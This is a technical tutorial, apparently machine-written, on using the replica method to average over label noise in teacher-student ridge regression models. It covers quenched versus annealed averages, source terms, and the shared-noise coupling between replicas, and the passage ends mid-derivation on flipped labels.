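# The replica method for averaging over training noise in teacher-student neural network models

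## Teacher, student and the average to be computed

The replica method is a technique from statistical physics for calculating the typical behaviour of a large system with random components that stay fixed. Neural network theorists use it to predict how well a network will do on new inputs after training on noisy data, without training any network. They usually work with a teacher-student model. One network, the teacher, labels a set of random inputs. Noise corrupts the labels, and a second network, the student, adjusts its weights to fit them. Because the theorist knows the teacher exactly, they can define precisely how far the student is from what it should have learned, which is seldom possible with real data.

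That distance depends on which examples the student got. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck describe a small network with 20 inputs and one output that learns from examples which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. About a million inputs are possible, and a few hundred training examples are enough to make the error rate small. But two training sets of the same size lead to different error rates, so they average over 1,000 training sets. The replica method replaces such simulations with a formula, which holds when the network and the training set are both large.

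### A linear student of a noisy linear teacher

The simplest model with all the necessary parts is linear. The teacher is a vector $w^\ast$ of $N$ weights with $|w^\ast|^2 = N$. The training set has $P$ inputs $x^1,\dots,x^P$, whose components are independent random numbers of mean zero and variance $1/N$. The label of example $\mu$ is

$$y^\mu = w^\ast\cdot x^\mu + \varepsilon^\mu ,$$

where the error $\varepsilon^\mu$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. With these units the clean output $w^\ast\cdot x$ has variance 1, so $\sigma^2$ is the ratio of noise to signal. Many papers use inputs of variance 1 and divide the output by $\sqrt N$ instead, which is the same model.

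The student is linear too. It has weights $w$ and output $w\cdot x$, and training means minimising the energy

$$H(w) = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\left(y^\mu - w\cdot x^\mu\right)^2 + \frac12 |w|^2 .$$

The first term penalises misfit to the labels and the second pulls the weights towards zero. A small $\lambda$ makes the student follow the labels closely, errors included; a very large $\lambda$ leaves it near $w=0$. Statisticians know this procedure as ridge regression. If $X$ is the $P\times N$ matrix with the inputs as rows, and $y$ the vector of labels, the minimum lies at

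$$\hat w = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y .$$

The generalisation error $E_g$ is the squared difference between student and noise-free teacher, averaged over new inputs. The components of a new input are uncorrelated, so the cross terms drop out and

$$E_g(w) = \frac{1}{N}|w-w^\ast|^2 .$$

The error $E_g$ is 1 for an untrained student with $w=0$ and 0 for a perfect student. Testing against noisy labels instead gives $E_g+\sigma^2$. Bordelon, Shan and colleagues use the same model in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, but their energy lacks the factor ½, which does not move the minimum.

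Because $\hat w$ has an explicit formula here, one could also compute the average error using random matrix theory. This makes the model a good one for learning the replica method, since every step can be checked independently. The replica method is most useful for students without such a formula.

### The Gibbs distribution and the free energy

Instead of working with the single vector $\hat w$, the method spreads the student over all weight vectors, with a preference for low energy:

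$$p(w) = \frac{e^{-\beta H(w)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{-\beta H(w)}\,dw .$$

This is the Gibbs distribution. The normalising integral $Z$ is the partition function, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature: the larger it is, the more strongly low energies dominate. In the linear model one can see exactly what the distribution looks like. The energy is quadratic, so

$$H(w)=H(\hat w)+\tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^{\mathsf T}A\,(w-\hat w),\qquad A = I+\tfrac1\lambda X^{\mathsf T}X ,$$

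and $p(w)$ is a Gaussian centred on the trained student with covariance $A^{-1}/\beta$. No eigenvalue of $A$ is below 1, so no weight has a variance above $1/\beta$. As $\beta\to\infty$ the cloud closes in on $\hat w$.

Carrying out the Gaussian integral gives the free energy,

$$F=-\frac1\beta\log Z = H(\hat w)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\log\det A+\frac{N}{2\beta}\log\frac{\beta}{2\pi}.$$

The last two terms vanish as $\beta\to\infty$, leaving the lowest energy that any student can reach on this training set. The minimisation has become an integral, which is easier to average. This is still the standard route. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026), which analyses students trained on selected examples, takes $N\to\infty$ and then $\beta\to\infty$ to recover the properties of the trained weights.

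A finite $\beta$ can have a Bayesian interpretation. If $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=\sigma^2$ in the linear model with Gaussian label noise, $p(w)$ is the posterior for the teacher's weights under a prior of variance 1 per weight. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) point out in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* that $Z$ then corresponds to what statisticians call the evidence.

### Label noise and thermal noise

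"Training noise" can mean either randomness in the training set or randomness in the training process, and a calculation that confuses the two goes wrong at the first step. The label noise $\varepsilon^\mu$ and the inputs are drawn once, with the training set, and stay fixed throughout training. Thermal noise arises during training, and the spread of the Gibbs distribution represents it. *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (Krogh and Hertz, 1992) calls these two kinds static and dynamic noise. It also finds that the effect of dynamic noise depends on where it enters. White noise on the inputs during training acts on average like the term $\tfrac12|w|^2$ and can help the student, while white noise on the weights or the output does harm.

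The two kinds enter the formulas in different places. Write $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for the thermal average, over $w$ drawn from the Gibbs distribution with the training set held fixed. For the linear student,

$$\langle E_g\rangle = \frac1N|\hat w-w^\ast|^2+\frac{1}{\beta N}\operatorname{tr}A^{-1},\qquad \hat w-w^\ast=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\lambda I)^{-1}(X^{\mathsf T}\varepsilon-\lambda w^\ast).$$

Thermal noise contributes only the trace term, which disappears as $\beta\to\infty$. Label noise sits inside $\hat w$, and no amount of cooling removes it.

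The two kinds of noise are still easy to confuse. In an earlier paper, *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, Krogh and Hertz add random kicks of strength $T$ to the training of a linear student without the $|w|^2$ term, and find that for $\alpha=P/N>1$ the kicks raise the error by $T\operatorname{tr}(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}/N$. Label noise raises the average error of the same student by $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}/N$. The two expressions differ only in the name of the constant, so a reader cannot tell from the final curve alone which noise is meant. From here on, "noise" without an adjective means label noise.

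The thermal average comes first, for one training set, and $\log Z$ already contains it. The average over labels and inputs, written $\mathbb E$, comes afterwards, outside the logarithm. *Universal mean field upper bound for the generalisation gap* (2022) describes this order as it would be carried out on a computer, by optimising the student for each training set and only then averaging over training sets.

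### Why the logarithm comes first

Averaging $Z$ itself would be far simpler, since $Z$ is an integral of a product with one factor per example, and independent factors average separately. But the mean of such a product is a poor guide to its typical value. Bordelon and colleagues illustrate this with a product of $m$ random factors, each equal to 1 or 2 with equal chance. Each factor has mean $3/2$, so the product has mean $(3/2)^m$. But about half the factors in a typical draw are 2s, so the typical product is about $2^{m/2}$, or roughly $1.41^m$. The mean is about 360 times the typical value for $m=100$, and about $4\times10^{25}$ times for $m=1000$.

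The excess comes mostly from draws in which two thirds of the factors are 2s, and for $m=1000$ the chance of seeing that many is around $10^{-26}$. The logarithm of the product varies much less relative to its mean. It is a sum of $m$ independent terms, with mean $\tfrac m2\log 2$ and a relative spread of $1/\sqrt m$, which is about 3% at $m=1000$.

Physicists call $\mathbb E\log Z$ the quenched average and $\log\mathbb E Z$ the annealed average. The terms come from metallurgy, where quenching a hot metal freezes its impurities in place and annealing gives them time to move. In the annealed average, the training set can shift along with the weights towards configurations with low energy.

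In the linear model this ruins the answer. Hold $w$ fixed and average over training sets, with Gaussian inputs and noise. Each residual $y-w\cdot x$ is then Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2+E_g(w)$, and

$$\mathbb E Z=\int dw\; e^{-\beta|w|^2/2}\left[1+\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\big(\sigma^2+E_g(w)\big)\right]^{-P/2}.$$

Large weights now shrink the integrand by a factor exponential in $\beta$, while a bad fit to the data shrinks it only by a power of $\beta$. At large $\beta$ the integral therefore comes entirely from weights near zero, and the annealed prediction is $E_g=1$ for every $\alpha$, meaning that the student learns nothing from any amount of data. This result comes from rare training sets whose labels all happen to be close to zero. The quenched formula of Bordelon and colleagues gives the correct error, which is about 0.011 with ten clean examples per weight and $\lambda=1$.

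The annealed average gives a lower bound on the free energy, because the logarithm is concave and Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb E\log Z\le\log\mathbb E Z$. Lucibello and Malatesta recommend this easier quantity as a bound. In the linear model at $\beta\to\infty$ the bound is zero, which is trivial, but at other settings it can be closer to the true value. Engel and Van den Broeck plot annealed and quenched curves together for their number-ranking network, and treat the annealed curve as an approximation and the quenched curve as exact.

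The average of $\log Z$ is useful only if it describes the single training set a student actually gets. A quantity is self-averaging if, for almost every large training set, it lies within a vanishing fraction of its mean. Normally $\log Z$ is self-averaging and $Z$ is not. Replica papers tend to assume self-averaging without proof. For example, *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) assumes that $\log Z$ obeys a large deviation principle, meaning that its distribution is exponentially sharp.

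For linear regression there are numbers. Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues (2026), in *Large deviations for linear regressions*, calculate how the minimum training loss varies from one training set to the next. With noise of variance 1 and no $|w|^2$ term, half the squared misfit per weight has the typical value $\xi_\ast=(\alpha-1)/2$ for $\alpha>1$, and the chance of finding $\xi$ instead falls off as $e^{-N\psi(\xi)}$ with

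$$\psi(\xi)=\xi-\xi_\ast-\xi_\ast\log\frac{\xi}{\xi_\ast}.$$

Simulations with 300 weights and 400 examples used up to a billion training sets and found excellent agreement. At this size, the exponential factor for a loss 50% above the typical one is about 0.009. With ten times as many weights and examples, the factor is $3\times10^{-21}$, so the average effectively gives the loss on every training set anyone will draw.

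### Getting the error out of log Z

The free energy tends to the minimum training energy, which is not the quantity of interest. To reach the generalisation error, add a small multiple of it to the energy:

$$H_J(w)=H(w)+J\,|w-w^\ast|^2,\qquad Z(J)=\int e^{-\beta H_J(w)}\,dw .$$

The added piece is a source term. Differentiating $Z(J)$ with respect to $J$ brings down a factor $-\beta|w-w^\ast|^2$ inside the integral. Dividing by $Z$, which is what differentiating the logarithm does, turns the integral into a thermal average:

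$$-\frac{1}{\beta N}\,\frac{\partial \log Z(J)}{\partial J}\bigg|_{J=0}=\frac1N\big\langle|w-w^\ast|^2\big\rangle=\langle E_g\rangle .$$

The source term is used only in the calculation, and we set $J$ to zero after taking the derivative. It cannot be part of the student's training because it contains the teacher's weights. Bordelon and colleagues write their source in the exponent without the factor $-\beta$, so their derivative differs from this one by a constant factor.

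A case with no data shows the machinery working. For $P=0$ the energy is $\tfrac12|w|^2$, and the Gaussian integral gives

$$-\frac{1}{\beta N}\log Z(J)=\frac{J}{1+2J}+\frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{\beta(1+2J)}{2\pi}.$$

Its derivative at $J=0$ is $1+1/\beta$. The 1 is the error of a student with all weights at zero. The $1/\beta$ comes from thermal noise and vanishes as $\beta\to\infty$.

Some averages need no source, because the energy already contains a parameter that multiplies the right quantity. Differentiating $F$ with respect to $1/\lambda$ gives half the summed squared misfit on the training set, and hence the training error. For the generalisation error, the full recipe is

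$$\overline{E_g}=-\lim_{\beta\to\infty}\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{\beta N}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial J}\,\mathbb E\log Z(J)\bigg|_{J=0}.$$

Everything on the right is routine to compute except $\mathbb E\log Z(J)$. The logarithm prevents us from applying the average directly to the product over examples, and the replica method is a way around this.

### Origins, and when to use the method

The reasoning was first developed for impure metals. Charbonneau (2022), in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*, credits the physicist Robert Brout with an early statement, in the late 1950s, that one must average $\log Z$ when impurities are frozen in place. Charbonneau finds the replica trick for computing this average in apparently independent work by Mark Kac, Sam Edwards and Shang-keng Ma around 1970. The trick became famous through spin glasses, alloys whose magnetic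 atoms freeze in irregular directions. Edwards and Philip Anderson published a theory of spin glasses in 1975, and David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick published a simplified model the same year. In *50 years of spin glass theory*, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (2025) remark that averaging $Z$ "would be easier but unphysical". Elizabeth Gardner applied the method to the perceptron, a one-layer network that outputs the sign of a weighted sum, in papers of 1987 and 1988. Earlier physicists had studied the activity of networks with fixed weights, whereas Gardner fixed the patterns to be learned and let the weights vary. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) recounts that this gave the typical number of networks making a given number of errors, and a capacity of $2N$ random patterns for $N$ weights. Those patterns followed no rule; for the teacher, which supplies one, Krogh and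 Hertz cite a 1989 paper by Gardner and Bernard Derrida. In *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989), Géza Györgyi and Naftali Tishby applied replicas to a perceptron learning from a noisy teacher perceptron. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, also covered rules that the student cannot represent.

Bordelon and colleagues list the conditions under which the method is worth trying. The problem should have many weights and a number of examples proportional to them. In the linear model with fixed $\lambda$, a student with far fewer examples than weights ends near $E_g=1$, and one with far more ends near 0, so the interesting part of the learning curve is at finite $\alpha$. The energy should be a convenient function, such as a low-degree polynomial or a sum of terms that each involve few variables. The average over the data must be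 possible to do analytically. The linear model easily meets this condition, because an example enters the energy only through its residual, which is a single Gaussian number once $w$ is fixed.

The target must also be self-averaging, which is the condition most easily overlooked. The generalisation error qualifies because it sums over $N$ weights. The student's error on a single test input varies between training sets however large $N$ is, so a replica calculation can give its distribution but not its value. Meeting all these conditions makes the calculation feasible but does not make the result a theorem, since one step of the method has no general proof.

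## Copying the student and averaging over the label noise first

In $\mathbb E\log Z$ the logarithm stands between the average and the product over examples. A whole-number power $Z^n$ has no such obstacle, because it is again an integral of a product with one factor per example. Powers also contain the logarithm, since for small $n$

$$Z^n=e^{n\log Z}=1+n\log Z+\tfrac12 n^2(\log Z)^2+\cdots$$

The replica method therefore computes $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ for $n=1,2,3,\dots$, finds a formula in $n$, and takes that formula to $n=0$.

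### Two forms of the replica identity

Averaging the expansion over training sets gives $\mathbb E[Z^n]=1+n\,\mathbb E\log Z+O(n^2)$. Subtracting 1 and dividing by $n$ isolates the quenched average:

$$\mathbb E\log Z=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\mathbb E[Z^n]-1}{n}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the averaged expansion instead, and using $\log(1+x)\approx x$, gives

$$\mathbb E\log Z=\lim_{n\to0}\frac1n\log\mathbb E[Z^n].$$

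Both are exact for any positive random $Z$ whose moments exist near $n=0$. There is no general proof for the later step, which takes the limit $n \to 0$ using a formula known only for whole-number $n$.

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) starts from the version with $\mathbb E[Z^n]-1$, while Bordelon and colleagues and Bartolucci and colleagues start from the version with $\log\mathbb E[Z^n]$. The two agree as $n\to0$ but can differ greatly at a small fixed $n$. For the earlier product of $m$ random factors, each equal to 1 or 2 with equal chance, $\mathbb E[Z^n]=\left(\tfrac{1+2^n}{2}\right)^m$. With $m=1000$, the correct value is $\mathbb E\log Z=346.6$. At $n=0.1$, the logarithmic form gives 352.6, while the other form gives about $2\times10^{16}$. The other form comes within 2% of the correct value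 only when $n$ is around $0.0001$.

The reason is that $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ is exponential in the size of the system, so its expansion is useful only when $n$ is much smaller than one over that size. The logarithmic form has the expansion

$$\frac1n\log\mathbb E[Z^n]=\mathbb E\log Z+\frac n2\operatorname{Var}(\log Z)+\cdots$$

For a self-averaging system, the mean and variance of $\log Z$ usually both grow like $N$, so the relative error depends on $n$ alone. This matters because replica calculations take $N\to\infty$ at fixed $n$ and only then $n\to0$. Papers that quote the form with $\mathbb E[Z^n]-1$ end up dividing the exponent of $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ by $n$, which amounts to using the logarithmic form.

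At $n=1$ the logarithmic form is $\log\mathbb E Z$, the annealed average, so varying $n$ from 0 to 1 interpolates between the quenched and annealed averages. *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets II* uses this by setting $n=1$ in the most difficult of its equations and keeping the $n=0$ version of the others. The result is easier to solve than the quenched theory and should be more accurate than a fully annealed one.

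A related identity does without the source term $J$. A thermal average has $Z$ in the denominator, and $1/Z=\lim_{n\to0}Z^{n-1}$. The factor $Z^{n-1}$ supplies $n-1$ further copies of the student, so

$$\mathbb E\langle E_g\rangle=\lim_{n\to0}\mathbb E\int\prod_{a=1}^n dw^a\;e^{-\beta\sum_a H(w^a)}\,E_g(w^1).$$

*A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) needs both identities because it takes a logarithm that depends on the curvature of the training loss and averages it over students drawn from a Gibbs distribution. One set of $n$ copies removes the denominator of the Gibbs distribution, a separate set of $s$ copies removes the logarithm, and both $n$ and $s$ go to zero.

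### Many students, one training set

For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ is a product of $n$ identical integrals. Giving each its own integration variable turns it into a single integral over $n$ students:

$$Z^n=\int\prod_{a=1}^n dw^a\;\exp\Big[-\beta\sum_{a=1}^n H(w^a)\Big].$$

Each $w^a$ is a replica with its own weights, but all $n$ energies contain the same inputs and noisy labels. For a given training set, the replicas are independent draws from the same Gibbs distribution. They become correlated once we average over training sets, because every replica has fitted the same random features of the data. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), a replica analysis of networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, traces the correlations between its replicas to this shared sample.

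The replicas must all share the same training set. If each had its own, the average would factorise into $(\mathbb E Z)^n$, and $\frac1n\log$ of that is the annealed average for every $n$. The $n$ replicas are only a way of writing $Z^n$, and nobody trains them as actual networks.

To prepare the average, write $u_a=(w^\ast-w^a)\cdot x$ for the residual that replica $a$ would have on an example with a clean label. The residual on the actual label is $y-w^a\cdot x=u_a+\varepsilon$. With $b=\beta/\lambda$, and because the $P$ examples are independent and identically distributed,

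$$\mathbb E[Z^n]=\int\prod_a dw^a\;e^{-\frac\beta2\sum_a|w^a|^2}\left(\mathbb E_{x,\varepsilon}\;e^{-\frac b2\sum_a(u_a+\varepsilon)^2}\right)^{P}.$$

All the randomness of the training set is now in one bracket, which involves only a single example. Any source term multiplies the part outside the bracket and does not affect the average.

### Which average comes first

This formula averages over the data before integrating over the weights, which reverses the order in the definition. Because the integrand is positive, both orders give the same result when $n$ is a positive integer, but averaging over the data first is much easier.

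Integrating over the weights first is possible for the linear student, and up to a constant it gives

$$\log Z=-\frac\beta2\,y^{\mathsf T}(XX^{\mathsf T}+\lambda I)^{-1}y-\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac1\lambda X^{\mathsf T}X\Big).$$

Averaging this over $X$ requires the eigenvalues of a large random matrix. For most nonlinear students there is no such formula, and we would have to average the logarithm of an unknown function of the data. With the weights fixed, each example enters only through $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and $\varepsilon$, and the average is an elementary integral. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) gives the same reason for using replicas. Its test inputs come from a different distribution than its training inputs, but this step is unchanged because the replicas share only the training set.

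Inside the bracket, one can average over the noise first, the inputs first, or both together. For integer $n$, the order does not affect the result. Starting with the noise is simpler because it adds the same number to every residual and is independent of the input, so for fixed $u_a$ the average requires a single one-dimensional integral.

Exchanging the average with the logarithm changes the result, because it replaces the quenched average with the annealed one. Some authors do this deliberately as an approximation, whose accuracy depends on whether the student can reproduce its labels. Seung and colleagues compared the approximation with the replica theory of the perceptron and found it very good for rules the student can represent exactly, but unreliable in general for other rules. *SETOL* (2025) uses this approximation in a theory of deep networks. It therefore assumes a teacher without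 training errors, and notes that a teacher with errors may require quenched averages. Noisy labels usually make the approximation unreliable because no student can fit them all, as in the linear model with $\alpha>1$.

### The label-noise integral

Let $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and write $S=\sum_a u_a$ for the sum of the clean residuals. Expanding the squares gives

$$-\frac b2\sum_a(u_a+\varepsilon)^2=-\frac b2\sum_a u_a^2-bS\varepsilon-\frac{nb}{2}\varepsilon^2 .$$

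The Gaussian density of the noise contributes $-\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2$. Together the terms in $\varepsilon$ are $-\tfrac12K\varepsilon^2-bS\varepsilon$, with

$$K=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+nb=\frac{1+nb\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Completing the square turns the integral over $\varepsilon$ into $\sqrt{2\pi/K}\;e^{b^2S^2/2K}$. Dividing by the normalisation $\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$ of the noise density, we get

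$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\,e^{-\frac b2\sum_a(u_a+\varepsilon)^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+nb\sigma^2}}\exp\left[-\frac b2\sum_a u_a^2+\frac{b^2\sigma^2}{2(1+nb\sigma^2)}\Big(\sum_a u_a\Big)^2\right].$$

Without noise, the exponent is a sum over replicas, so for a given input the exponential splits into one factor per replica. Averaging over the noise adds the square of a sum, which contains products $u_au_b$ of different replicas. These products couple the replicas because they all share the same noise. The new term is positive, so it gives extra weight to sets of replicas that miss the clean label in the same direction.

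A rearrangement shows what the coupling does. Let $\bar u=S/n$ be the average residual of the replicas. Then the exponent equals

$$-\frac{\beta}{2\lambda}\sum_a(u_a-\bar u)^2-\frac{\beta}{2(\lambda+n\beta\sigma^2)}\,n\bar u^2 .$$

Averaging over the label noise leaves the penalty on differences between replicas unchanged. It reduces the penalty on a residual that all replicas share, as if $\lambda$ had grown to $\lambda+n\beta\sigma^2$, because a shared residual may just be the noise in the label.

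Two replicas with $b=\sigma^2=1$ illustrate this. If their clean residuals are $1$ and $-1$, the exponent is $-1$ with or without noise. If both residuals are $1$, noise raises the exponent from $-1$ to $-\tfrac13$. Including the prefactor $1/\sqrt3$, the pair with equal residuals has a weight of 0.41 and the pair with opposite residuals has 0.21, whereas both pairs would have the same weight with clean labels.

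### The same result with auxiliary variables

Many papers reach this point by another route, which generalises better. It replaces each squared residual by a linear term, using the identity

$$e^{-\frac b2 r^2}=\int\frac{d\phi}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-\frac12\phi^2-i\sqrt b\,r\phi},$$

known as the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation. With one auxiliary variable $\phi_a$ per replica and $r=u_a+\varepsilon$, the noise appears only in the factor $e^{-i\sqrt b\,\varepsilon\sum_a\phi_a}$. Its Gaussian average is $e^{-\frac12b\sigma^2(\sum_a\phi_a)^2}$, and what remains is

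$$\int\prod_a\frac{d\phi_a}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\exp\left[-\frac12\,\phi^{\mathsf T}\big(I+b\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\big)\phi-i\sqrt b\sum_a u_a\phi_a\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of $n$ ones, so that every entry of $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$ is 1. Bartolucci and colleagues proceed in this order, introducing the auxiliary variables, integrating over the noise and then averaging over the inputs.

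To see that nothing has changed, integrate over the $\phi_a$. The integral equals $\det(M)^{-1/2}e^{-\frac b2u^{\mathsf T}M^{-1}u}$ with $M=I+b\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$, and

$$\det M=1+nb\sigma^2,\qquad M^{-1}=I-\frac{b\sigma^2}{1+nb\sigma^2}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T},$$

which reproduces the earlier formula term by term. The advantage of this route is that the noise need not be Gaussian. Any additive noise enters through its characteristic function $\mathbb E\,e^{-ik\varepsilon}$ at $k=\sqrt b\sum_a\phi_a$. If the noise is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal chance, for example, the factor is $\cos\big(\sigma\sqrt b\sum_a\phi_a\big)$. In every case the noise acts on the sum of the auxiliary variables and on nothing else.

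The matrix $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$ also gives the most compact statement of the result. Collect the actual residuals $r_a=u_a+\varepsilon$ of one example in a vector. For fixed weights, their covariance over random inputs and noise is

$$\mathbb E[r_ar_b]=\mathbb E[u_au_b]+\sigma^2\quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } b .$$

Label noise adds $\sigma^2$ to every entry of the replicas' covariance matrix, including those off the diagonal. The rest of each entry, $\mathbb E[u_au_b]$, comes from averaging over the inputs and is an overlap.

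Published notation can obscure the fact that the replicas share the same noise. Canatar and colleagues write the noise as $\epsilon^a$, with a replica index, which looks like a separate draw for each replica, but its covariance $\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$ makes all the $\epsilon^a$ equal. Bordelon and colleagues derive the correct matrix and use it in the exponent, but print $\sigma^2I$ in the normalising factor of the same integral. Their final learning curve corresponds to the correct matrix. Carrying the misprint through the rest of the calculation would give a different answer.

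### What goes wrong with separate noise

Suppose we do make that slip and draw the noise separately for each replica. Then $\sigma^2$ appears on the diagonal of the covariance matrix only, and the noise average splits into a product of $n$ factors,

$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\,e^{-\frac b2(u_a+\varepsilon)^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b\sigma^2}}\exp\left[-\frac{\beta}{2(\lambda+\beta\sigma^2)}\,u_a^2\right].$$

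The noise no longer couples the replicas. It has disappeared into a constant and a change of $\lambda$ to $\lambda+\beta\sigma^2$.

Averaging $Z$ over the noise first and then applying replicas to the inputs alone is another mistake that leads to the same formula. It replaces $Z$ by $\mathbb E_\varepsilon Z$, whose $n$-th power contains $n$ independent noise averages. Using separate noise for each replica is therefore the same as taking the annealed average over the noise, even if the inputs are treated correctly.

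In the zero-temperature limit $\beta\to\infty$, the effective ridge $\lambda+\beta\sigma^2$ becomes infinite, the student's weights shrink to zero, and the predicted error is $E_g=1$ at any $\alpha$, as in the fully annealed average. In the present calculation, the noise alone makes the labels zero, by cancelling the teacher's signal with $\varepsilon=-w^\ast\cdot x$ on each example.

With ten examples per weight, $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the formula of Canatar and colleagues gives a true error of about 0.02 for the trained student. With separate noise, the prediction is about 0.3 at $\beta=100$ and 0.98 at $\beta=10{,}000$. The mistake can go unnoticed at high temperature, where $\beta\sigma^2$ is small compared with $\lambda$.

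It also goes unnoticed at $n=1$, because the two matrices are equal when there is only one replica. They first differ at $n=2$. With both clean residuals at zero and $b\sigma^2=1$, shared noise gives $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ and separate noise gives $\tfrac12$.

A further test uses a student whose weights equal the teacher's, so that all $u_a=0$. This student misses each noisy label by exactly $\varepsilon$, and its mean energy per example is $\sigma^2/2\lambda$. The shared-noise formula gives

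$$-\frac{1}{n\beta}\log\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+nb\sigma^2}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}\qquad(n\to0),$$

as it should. Separate noise gives $\frac{1}{2\beta}\log(1+\beta\sigma^2/\lambda)$, which vanishes as $\beta\to\infty$. A calculation in which noise costs the perfect student no energy has treated the noise as separate.

### A check without the inputs

The linear model allows a complete test of the noise average, including the limit $n\to0$. Hold the inputs fixed and let only the noise vary. Write $y_0=Xw^\ast$ for the clean labels and $G=(XX^{\mathsf T}+\lambda I)^{-1}$. In the formula for $\log Z$ above, the noise appears only in the quadratic term, so we can average the logarithm directly:

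$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\log Z=-\frac\beta2\left(y_0^{\mathsf T}Gy_0+\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}G\right)+\text{terms without noise}.$$

The replica route averages $Z^n$ instead, which is a Gaussian integral over all $P$ noise values. Its result is

$$\frac1n\log\mathbb E_\varepsilon Z^n=-\frac\beta2\,y_0^{\mathsf T}\big(XX^{\mathsf T}+(\lambda+n\beta\sigma^2)I\big)^{-1}y_0-\frac{1}{2n}\log\det\big(I+n\beta\sigma^2G\big)+\text{the same terms}.$$

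As $n\to0$, the first term tends to $-\frac\beta2y_0^{\mathsf T}Gy_0$ and the second to $-\frac\beta2\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}G$, which matches the direct average. At $n=1$ the ridge is $\lambda+\beta\sigma^2$, the same as with separate noise. The formula is valid for every positive $n$, so continuing it from whole numbers to zero requires no guess here, although it does when the inputs are random too.

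The noise always enters through the product $n\beta\sigma^2$. Describing a typical training set therefore requires sending $n$ to zero before sending $\beta$ to infinity, or at least keeping $n\beta$ small. Bartolucci and colleagues deliberately hold $n\beta$ fixed. Then $Z^n$ tends to an exponential of the minimum energy, and its average depends on the whole distribution of that minimum, including the values from rare training sets.

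### Noise that depends on the input

Suppose the noise variance is a function $\sigma^2(x)$ of the input, instead of being independent of it as assumed so far. With the weights and the input held fixed, the $u_a$ are still plain numbers, so the noise integral gives the same result as before with $\sigma^2(x)$ in place of $\sigma^2$. This result now depends on $x$ through both the residuals and the variance, so the average over inputs has to treat the two together.

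When the variance of the label noise depends on the input, the difficulty of the average depends on the form of that dependence. If the variance depends only on the length of the input, the calculation doesn't change for large $N$, because for Gaussian inputs $|x|^2$ has mean 1 and a relative spread of $\sqrt{2/N}$, which makes the variance practically constant. If the variance depends on the teacher's output $w^\ast\cdot x$, we need the joint distribution of that output and the residuals. This distribution depends on the scalar product of each replica's weights with the teacher's, which the simple model does not need at this stage.

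If the mean of an error depends on the input, the error is part of the rule, and one cannot integrate it out before the inputs. Canatar and colleagues face such a case because their teacher has components that the student cannot represent. These components are fixed functions of the input, but they are uncorrelated with everything the student can express. Treating the residuals as jointly Gaussian, Canatar and colleagues find that these components add their variance to every entry of the covariance matrix, as label noise does.

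Now suppose the noise is in the inputs, so that the teacher labels $x$ but the training set records $x+\eta$, where each component of $\eta$ has variance $\tau^2/N$. The residual of replica $a$ then contains $-w^a\cdot\eta$, which depends on that replica's weights. The covariance matrix therefore gains $\tau^2\,w^a\cdot w^b/N$ instead of a constant, even though the replicas share $\eta$ just as they share $\varepsilon$. If the noise variance differs between coordinates, the scalar product must weight each coordinate by its variance. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* uses such a weighted overlap alongside the ordinary one.

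### Flipped labels and the general rule

Many kinds of label noise are not additive. In classification the label is a class, and an error replaces it by another class. The general rule covers all of them. Let $P(y\mid w^\ast\cdot x)$ be the probability that the training set shows the label $y$ when the teacher's clean output is $w^\ast\cdot x$, and let $\ell(y,w\cdot x)$ be the energy of one example. Then the bracket for a single example becomes

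$$\mathbb E_x\int dy\;P(y\mid w^\ast\cdot x)\prod_{a=1}^n e^{-\beta\,\ell(y,\,w^a\cdot x)} ,$$

with a sum in place of the integral if the labels are discrete. There is one factor for the teacher and $n$ factors for the students, all with the same $y$. The linear model is the case in which $P$ is a Gaussian around $w^\ast\cdot x$ and $\ell=(y-w\cdot x)^2/2\lambda$. Separate noise would mean one integral over $y$ for each student.

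Flipped labels make the difference easy to see. Let the clean label be $+1$ or $-1$, let a fraction $p$ of the labels be flipped, and let the energy count a student's errors on the training labels. If $k$ of the $n$ replicas disagree with the clean label, the sum over the two possible labels is

$$(1-p)\,e^{-\beta k}+p\,e^{-\beta(n-k)} .$$

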